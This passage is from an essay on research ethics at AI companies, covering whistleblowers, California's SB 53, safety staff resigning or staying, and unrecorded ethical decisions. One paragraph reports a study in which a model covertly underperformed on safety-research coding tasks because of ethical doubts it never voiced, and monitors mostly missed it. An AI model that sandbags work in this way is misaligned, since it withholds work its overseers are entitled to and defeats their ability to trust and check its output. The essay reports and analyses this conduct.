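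People whose job is to raise ethical concerns may face more risk than these averages suggest. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that people in technology companies take great personal risk when they raise ethics issues, especially if they come from marginalised backgrounds. The best-known example is Timnit Gebru, who led work on AI ethics at Google. She lost her job in 2020 in a dispute over whether she could publish a paper on the environmental costs and biases of ever larger language models, a technology Google was developing. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) says that Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

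### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026 and gives more protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of these models may not punish such employees for reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally.

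SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That covers a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The law would not protect the engineer who objected to the flood insurance software, or a researcher who objected to a deceptive experiment like the one in Zurich, though other laws might. It protects people who report a danger, but it does not protect telling a newspaper or give people a right to refuse the work.

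This protection makes trained judgement more useful, because an employee who recognises a serious danger can report it with less fear. But a legal right to report does not help someone who fails to notice the danger, and the law requires no ethics training.

### Leaving and staying

Two resignations in 2026 raised the question of what safety-minded staff should do when they lose confidence in their employer. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risks of AI surged afterwards, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and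 slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson's job had given him an unusually good view of the company's safety work, but outsiders cannot independently settle the disagreement.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, made the general case for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argued that people who leave can speak more freely and deprive the company of their skills and reputation, and that if enough people left together, the company might have to change course. An engineer interviewed by Widder and colleagues thought a threat to resign carried more weight when several coworkers made it at once.

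Others argue that dissenters do more good by staying, because a company can usually hire somebody else, who may care less about safety. One engineer who turned down a contract on ethical grounds regretted it when the company found another contractor, and thought it might have been better to take the job and do it badly. Another suggested working up to a senior position and changing priorities from there, though he recognised that this would mean compromising his ideals on the way up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed despite his worries. *AISN #81* reports that he put the risk of human extinction from AI above 10% within a decade, while judging current models to be low-risk.

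In the finance study, firms that lost more of the advisers who had passed the older, ethics-heavy exam were more likely to have a scandal the next year. This is some indirect evidence for both sides. The advisers may have restrained their colleagues until they left, which would favour staying. But they may have left because they saw trouble coming, in which case staying might have achieved little.

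Much depends on how easily the company can replace someone and whether that person has any influence over releases. A scientist whose objection can delay a model probably does more good inside than one whose reports nobody reads. Departures also have a cumulative effect. If the most cautious people leave, those who remain will on average be more willing to take risks, and the company's self-assessments will reflect that. The company will then need outside review more than it did before.

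### When AI does the research

Advice to human researchers covers a shrinking share of the work, because AI systems now write much of the code at leading companies and run a growing number of experiments. Models also played a central part in finding the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December, though people still decided whether to publish those findings. But models, which have never taken an ethics course, now make many of the smaller decisions that arise during a project, which Guillemin and Gillam thought no committee could foresee.

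OpenAI (2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks presented as research on making AI more capable. The difference was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which it did not raise with the people who had assigned it. OpenAI thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. Its monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

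The engineer who deliberately built a bad spam tool did something similar, but a model can repeat the behaviour across thousands of tasks. Teaching people research ethics does not directly prevent this, though it could help those who assign the tasks to notice which ones deserve an objection and to check work that nobody has objected to. How well models handle such decisions depends on how companies train and test them, and the evidence from human ethics courses does not apply to models.

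### The decisions nobody hears about

All these cases became public because something went wrong, somebody resigned or a company chose to announce what it had done. A doctoral student who deletes a nearly finished model because it is too easy to misuse produces no paper or news story. Case reports therefore cannot show how often trained judgement has prevented harm. They also miss many failures, such as a harmful dataset that nobody has traced to its source. The Zurich case is incomplete too, because the committee reviewed three other studies in the same project and the public knows almost nothing about how its advice affected them.

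Some of the missing decisions could be counted. From 2027 California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of employees' reports under SB 53, but it will not include concerns that managers resolved informally or employees never raised. An anonymous survey could ask AI researchers whether they have ever withheld, delayed or redesigned a project because of possible harm, much as the 2009 survey of American life scientists did for dual-use research. It should also ask whether they had taken an ethics course, who else was involved in the decision, and what they released despite having doubts. Outside experts could then judge descriptions of the projects without knowing which researchers had taken a course. Without that step, every withheld project would count as a success, including those that would have done no harm.
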